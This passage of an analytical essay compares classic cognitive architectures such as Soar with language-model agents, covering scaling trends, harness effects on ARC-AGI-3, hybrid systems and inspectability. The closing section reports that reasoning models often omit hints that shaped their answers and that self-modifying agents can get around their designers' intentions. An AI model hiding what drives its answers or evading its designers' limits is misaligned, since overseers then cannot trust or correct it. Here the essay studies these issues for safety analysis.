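Goertzel presents Hyperon as part of what comes after scaling, so whether scaling is running out matters to his case. In May 2026 he wrote that the returns had flattened over the last two generations of models, with ten times the training computation now giving roughly twice the performance on benchmarks, which he doesn't name. That ratio is evidence of flattening only if a tenfold increase in computation used to more than double performance.

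Six months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

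*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzes loss figures for 13 models, all measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

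So progress in pretraining was speeding up at OpenAI when Goertzel wrote that the curve had flattened, although the public didn't have the figures yet. His description fits the preceding years better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on perplexity, although it came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

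The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of ordinary research gains at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability don't show the same break.

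However, none of these objections shows that progress is slowing. In December, Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presented a curve for Anthropic's models on which the loss also falls over time. METR separately estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

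All of this concerns progress over time, but Goertzel's claim was about returns to computation. OpenAI's graph can't settle that claim because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would love to see the same plot against training computation. Loss can fall faster because a company uses more computation, because it has better algorithms or data, or for both reasons. If a developer triples the computation and makes each unit three times as effective, the result is like a ninefold increase in computation.

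These other gains cut the computation needed for a given capability severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though the estimates are very uncertain. To find the sources of such gains, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of each year's public data and public training recipe. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They add that the model improvements were probably most valuable for making larger amounts of computation usable.

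People have put a great deal of ingenuity into neural networks since 2019, but much of it went into work such as filtering web pages and keeping large training runs stable. The recipes Patel and Han compared didn't improve by adding a declarative memory or a planner.

### Marcus and LeCun

Some prominent critics of LLMs don't want to return to the older architectures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. One of his early examples of neural networks' limits was a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. The training numbers are all even, so they all end in 0. Given 1111, the network tends to output 1110. A person would guess that the rule is "repeat the input", but the network learns each digit separately, and none of its training answers ended in 1. A program with a variable doesn't have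 this problem, because "return x" works for every x.

Modern LLMs can copy numbers, but whether they still fail in similar ways on harder cases is an open question. When Nvidia's chief executive claimed that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded with ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, according to the AGI Society. The two would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is impressive evidence on the proof task, but it doesn't show that a system can translate arbitrary proofs.

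Proof checking also gives Marcus some support, since a neural network writes the formal proof and a rule-based program checks it. But the rules are in a tool that the network uses, so this doesn't show that the network needs a symbolic reasoner built into it.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed another alternative in 2022. In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the outcomes, and a cost module scores them. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs. The agent looks for the sequence with the lowest cost, takes the first action and plans again. This is a lot like Soar trying moves on an imagined copy of the eight puzzle, except that LeCun's agent learns its world model from data instead of getting it from a programmer. Part of the cost module is fixed, to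 give the agent basic drives, but most of the rest is learned.

In 2025 researchers at Meta tested part of this idea with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects to match a picture of the goal, in two laboratories it had no data from. This is good evidence that a world model can learn from video, but moving objects is a very small part of what LeCun wants the full design to do. If he turns out to be right, the builders of cognitive architectures chose reasonable components but used a poor method to build them.

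Needing a new design wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by much. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the time since the last breakthrough gives a rough guide to the wait for the next. On one version of this rule, if the last breakthrough was t years ago, the chance of waiting more than another s years is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old, so the chance of something equally important arriving within three more years is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

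This rule is crude and uses a single past breakthrough in each case. Alexander's other argument seems stronger to me. If scaling stalled, he argues, the big laboratories would quickly try existing alternatives with enormous computing power. That could give Hyperon or LeCun's design a chance. But Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, so his argument offers little hope for Soar in its present form.

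### How opinion has shifted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Most of the results described above came after the survey. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", though he has an obvious interest in people believing it. Goertzel sees opinion moving the other way, and cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as now saying that scaling needs to be combined with better memory and changes in architecture.

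These views are less opposed than they seem, because the meaning of "current approaches" has changed. The leading systems now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, and run inside software that gives them tools and a memory. Someone who answered "unlikely" in 2025 could credit these systems' success to scaling, or see it as a sign that scaling needed the extra parts.

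## Are language-model agents a new kind of cognitive architecture?

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory, tools and the ability to act. The software that supplies these, called a harness, does some of the jobs that Soar's memories and decision cycle do. In that broad sense a language agent has a cognitive architecture. But the usual definition also separates the architecture from the knowledge it holds, which is hard to do for a language agent because the model's parameters contain facts about the world, skills such as writing code, and much of the judgment about what to do next.

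### Language agents in Soar's terms

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a common vocabulary for these agents, called CoALA, which borrows heavily from Soar. A CoALA agent has a working memory that persists between calls to the model. It may also have long-term memories for past episodes, for facts and for skills. It can take four kinds of action:

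- Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory.
- Reasoning uses the model to produce new contents for working memory.
- Learning writes to long-term memory.
- Grounding acts on the outside world, for example by moving a robot or opening a web page.

In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to choose one learning or grounding action, carries it out and starts again.

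Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, shows how this works. When it has no current task, the model reads a text description of the situation and proposes one, such as killing a zombie. The harness fetches relevant programs that Voyager wrote earlier and stored in a library. The model then writes a new program, and the harness runs it. If there is no sword in the inventory, the new program calls an old one that makes a stone sword. In the next cycle, the model reads what happened and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager adds the new program to the library; otherwise, the model revises the code and tries again.

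In Soar, a programmer would normally have to write rules that propose fighting a zombie, rank it against other options, carry it out and recognize success. Voyager's model does all of this without task-specific rules, though people still wrote the loop, the prompts and the method for searching the library. Voyager did better with the library than without it.

Sumers and colleagues justify the borrowing with an analogy between language models and production rules. A production rule rewrites one piece of text or memory as another. A language model takes a text X and may extend it in many ways:

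$$X \to X\,Y_i \quad \text{with probability } P(Y_i \mid X)$$

Given "a zombie is coming and there is no sword", a hand-written rule always adds the same continuation, while a language model might add "make a sword" with probability 0.7 and "run away" with probability 0.2. The model can therefore still produce a continuation in situations that no programmer anticipated, where hand-written rules fail.

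The analogy between language models and production systems is loose, however. Anyone can read a production rule's conditions. Soar also uses rules to propose actions and separate preferences to choose between them, whereas a language model's probabilities combine both steps. CoALA is broad enough to describe even SayCan, a kitchen robot with 551 fixed skills that couldn't reason, retrieve or learn in CoALA's sense. A vocabulary that fits almost any agent is useful for comparing designs, but being able to describe an agent with it isn't evidence that a good agent needs Soar's parts.

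In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), Soar developers Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird identified solutions that several older architectures had reached more or less independently. These include a cycle of observing, deciding and acting; separate memories for skills, facts and experiences; and turning the results of slow reasoning into fast procedures. They then looked for the same patterns in language agents and predicted that developers would need to add or strengthen any that were missing or weak. Repeated discovery is a reasonable sign that a pattern solves a real problem, but it doesn't show that the old solution is still the best one when a language model is used for most of the reasoning.

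### What has reappeared

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It compares ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION, LIDA and Sigma, with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialized systems, as of July 26, 2026. It doesn't treat features as equivalent just because they share a label such as "memory" or "planning". For example, a checkpoint that saves an agent's state doesn't count as Soar's way of handling an impasse, because it doesn't identify why the agent is stuck or open a separate workspace for solving the problem.

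They rated each match on how fully the modern system implements the old mechanism. The scale runs from a resemblance in concept, through a mechanism that operates automatically, to one that experience can change. Nine of the ten architectures had at least one match in the top two levels. The exception was Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech-understanding system in which specialized programs took turns improving a shared partial solution.

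Direct inheritance was much rarer. Among the best matches, Fan and Lan found a documented line of descent only for the belief-desire-intention tradition, in which an agent commits to a plan and keeps to it until it has a reason to reconsider. Most of the other resemblances seem to come from engineers meeting the same problems again. The older researchers apparently identified real problems, but their successors often managed without using their work.

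When Soar reaches an impasse, it identifies the type, works on it in a protected substate, and compiles the result into a rule. No system in the review has this full sequence, but separate systems have parts of it. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up ways to recover, Shepherd can branch off a copy of an agent's run and later undo it, and Reflexion stores lessons from failed attempts.

The last step may be the hardest to copy. Soar can work out when a new rule should apply because it has a record of which facts each earlier rule used. A language model leaves no such record. Voyager instead stores a whole program and retrieves it by similarity to the new task, so it can retrieve a skill that doesn't work there.

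Fan and Lan's ratings are provisional. A single coder assigned them, and each one describes the best example found rather than typical practice. Absence from the review is weak evidence that something doesn't exist. Fan and Lan first identified six missing combinations of mechanisms, then found that a system called GraSP already had one of them. They don't claim that the older mechanisms improve performance. To test that, someone would have to build Soar's full sequence into a language agent and compare the agent's performance with and without the sequence.

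### How much the harness matters

Changing the harness can greatly change an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal, and players are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum reasoning effort. That harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. At the same effort, Astra scored 98.6% with a harness that also kept its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It scored 99.9% with the second harness at a different reasoning setting.

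OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the likely cause, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

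These results are strong evidence that an agent needs persistent state, but much weaker evidence for a traditional cognitive architecture. The successful harness has no separate stores for facts and episodes, no activation equation and no procedure for ranking operators. It mostly preserves the model's own reasoning, and the model learned in training what to include in that reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gain may come from no longer removing reasoning the model had learned to rely on.

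There is better evidence for hand-designed structure. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 38.3%. Schema replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but these replays are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

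Weeks later, Astra did something similar without Schema. Its notes for one game used a compact code of its own, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for changing the length of a colored mechanism. When testers gave it a place to run programs, it wrote a maze solver for another game, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Astra's behavior does support Marcus's view that explicit symbolic models are useful, but because Astra devised this notation itself, the behavior doesn't show that designers need to build in a symbolic component.

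Prize entries give mixed evidence. ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning entry with a generator of candidate moves and an arbiter to choose between them, much like Soar's cycle of proposal and selection, but the entry's top-scoring run had all of these components switched off. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in the first-place paper, by Alexis Fox and coauthors, a model has a complete record of what it has seen and done and can search it with code. This works much like Soar's memory for past episodes.

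These results favor giving agents memory and a way to test ideas, with as little fixed procedure as possible. Newer models may also need less help with memory. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, though it still reached 100% when it could keep its reasoning.

### Joining symbolic systems to neural ones

Some researchers have combined the two kinds of system. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), Kirk, Wray and colleagues had a Soar agent control a simulated robot that was learning to tidy a kitchen, put away groceries and organize an office. For each object, GPT-3 suggested several goals, such as putting a mug in a cupboard. Soar checked whether it could interpret each suggestion, whether the objects mentioned were in the room and whether the robot could carry out the task. It sent faulty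 suggestions back for repair, and the language model then chose among those that passed.

The robot achieved 77 to 94% of its goals without human help, depending on the task. With prompting alone, it achieved roughly a third to two-thirds. When a person could also approve or reject suggestions, it achieved all of them. This is good evidence that Soar could use its knowledge of the situation to catch a language model's mistakes. However, GPT-3 was a weak model by current standards and couldn't see the room. A model that can see it should suggest fewer goals involving objects that aren't there.

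In *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote rules for Soar from a description of the water jug problem, in which a player must measure an exact amount of water using jugs of fixed sizes. Soar ran the rules, and a second model read the results and suggested improvements. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time. Its rules needed on average 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, about a thousandth as many as the baseline methods.

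If this worked for hard problems, it would remove the main practical obstacle to using Soar, which is the labor of writing rules. But the water jug problem is very easy. Jugs of five and three liters can hold only 24 combinations of whole-liter amounts, so a simple search can check them all. The models also had access to example rules from Soar's website, including a standard solution to this problem. The experiment shows that models can write and improve Soar code, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could give Soar broad knowledge.

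In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger test AlexNot, a program with no neural network, on a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. AlexNot evolves small programs and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, using basic ideas such as counting and movement. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest.

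| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| NVARC alone | 24.0% | 2025 private evaluation |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Neural model with 76 million parameters | 35.69% | Public contest leaderboard |
| 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | Private evaluation |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's results page |

The combination probably did better than either part alone, though the scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. AlexNot also costs only about $0.000035 per task, compared with $0.20 for last year's contest winners. But the small neural model in the table, which Faisal says its developers trained from scratch, did slightly better than the combination. The current best score on ARC Prize's *Results* page is about three times as high. Case and Danger present AlexNot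 as proof that symbolic methods can still add something, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Would these agents be easier to inspect?

Some researchers favor explicit architectures for safety, even if they aren't the fastest route to AGI. In a system like Soar, researchers can read the goals and the contents of working memory, and the log of which rules fired records the actual computation. They can sometimes also prove things about the system's behavior. In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues modeled an automated copilot in a cognitive architecture, including its response to an engine failure during takeoff. They translated the model into a formal language so that software could search for situations in which the model would break specified requirements.

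Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, extends part of this argument to language-model agents. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), he argued that developers could state such an agent's main goals and read its plans in English. He has also proposed that each plan go through a separate review step before the agent acts on it. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), Liu, Arumugam and colleagues similarly argue that a design copied from a known theory of thinking is easier for people to interpret. One of their examples is a planner with six modules, including one each for breaking up tasks, proposing actions and watching for errors.

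All six modules in the planner are language models, so knowing what job each one does not reveal how it does it. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that such models are opaque, which makes agents harder to analyze and control than a set of readable rules. A reviewer built from the same model as the planner may also share its blind spots.

The model's written reasoning only partly solves this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, mentioned using the hint in only about 25% of these cases. Unlike Soar's record of fired rules, then, a model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out something that affected the answer.

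Readability may also conflict with performance. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it relied on a reasoning state that ARC Prize couldn't see, and 62.7% when it relied on notes that outsiders could read. OpenAI may be able to read more than outsiders can, and a different harness might make better use of visible notes. But for now, developers who want the best results have a reason to keep the less readable kind of memory.

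This suggests that the language model's role in the architecture matters a great deal. In NL2GenSym, the model writes rules in advance and Soar runs them, so people can inspect or test the rules before anything acts on them. In Voyager, the model decides what to do as it goes along. NL2GenSym's approach is much safer to audit, but so far it has solved only water jug puzzles.

Even someone who understood every rule in TacAir-Soar couldn't foresee all the ways the rules might interact. A system with just 40 independent yes-or-no facts in working memory has about a trillion possible states. Formal methods can often avoid checking each state, but they prove only the properties that someone thought to specify, and they rely on a model of the world that may leave out something important.

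Agents that change themselves make this harder. Sumers and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its skills or code can introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions. Goertzel's OmegaClaw can now change its own code, so an inspection of it may be out of date after the next edit.

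The more dependable safety benefit of an explicit architecture may be control over what the agent can change. Sumers and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that can record its dealings with customers but can only read the inventory and its own code. Ordinary software can enforce that limit even if nobody understands the model. But the limit also prevents the assistant from improving its own procedures, which is one of the abilities that people building AGI most want in an agent.
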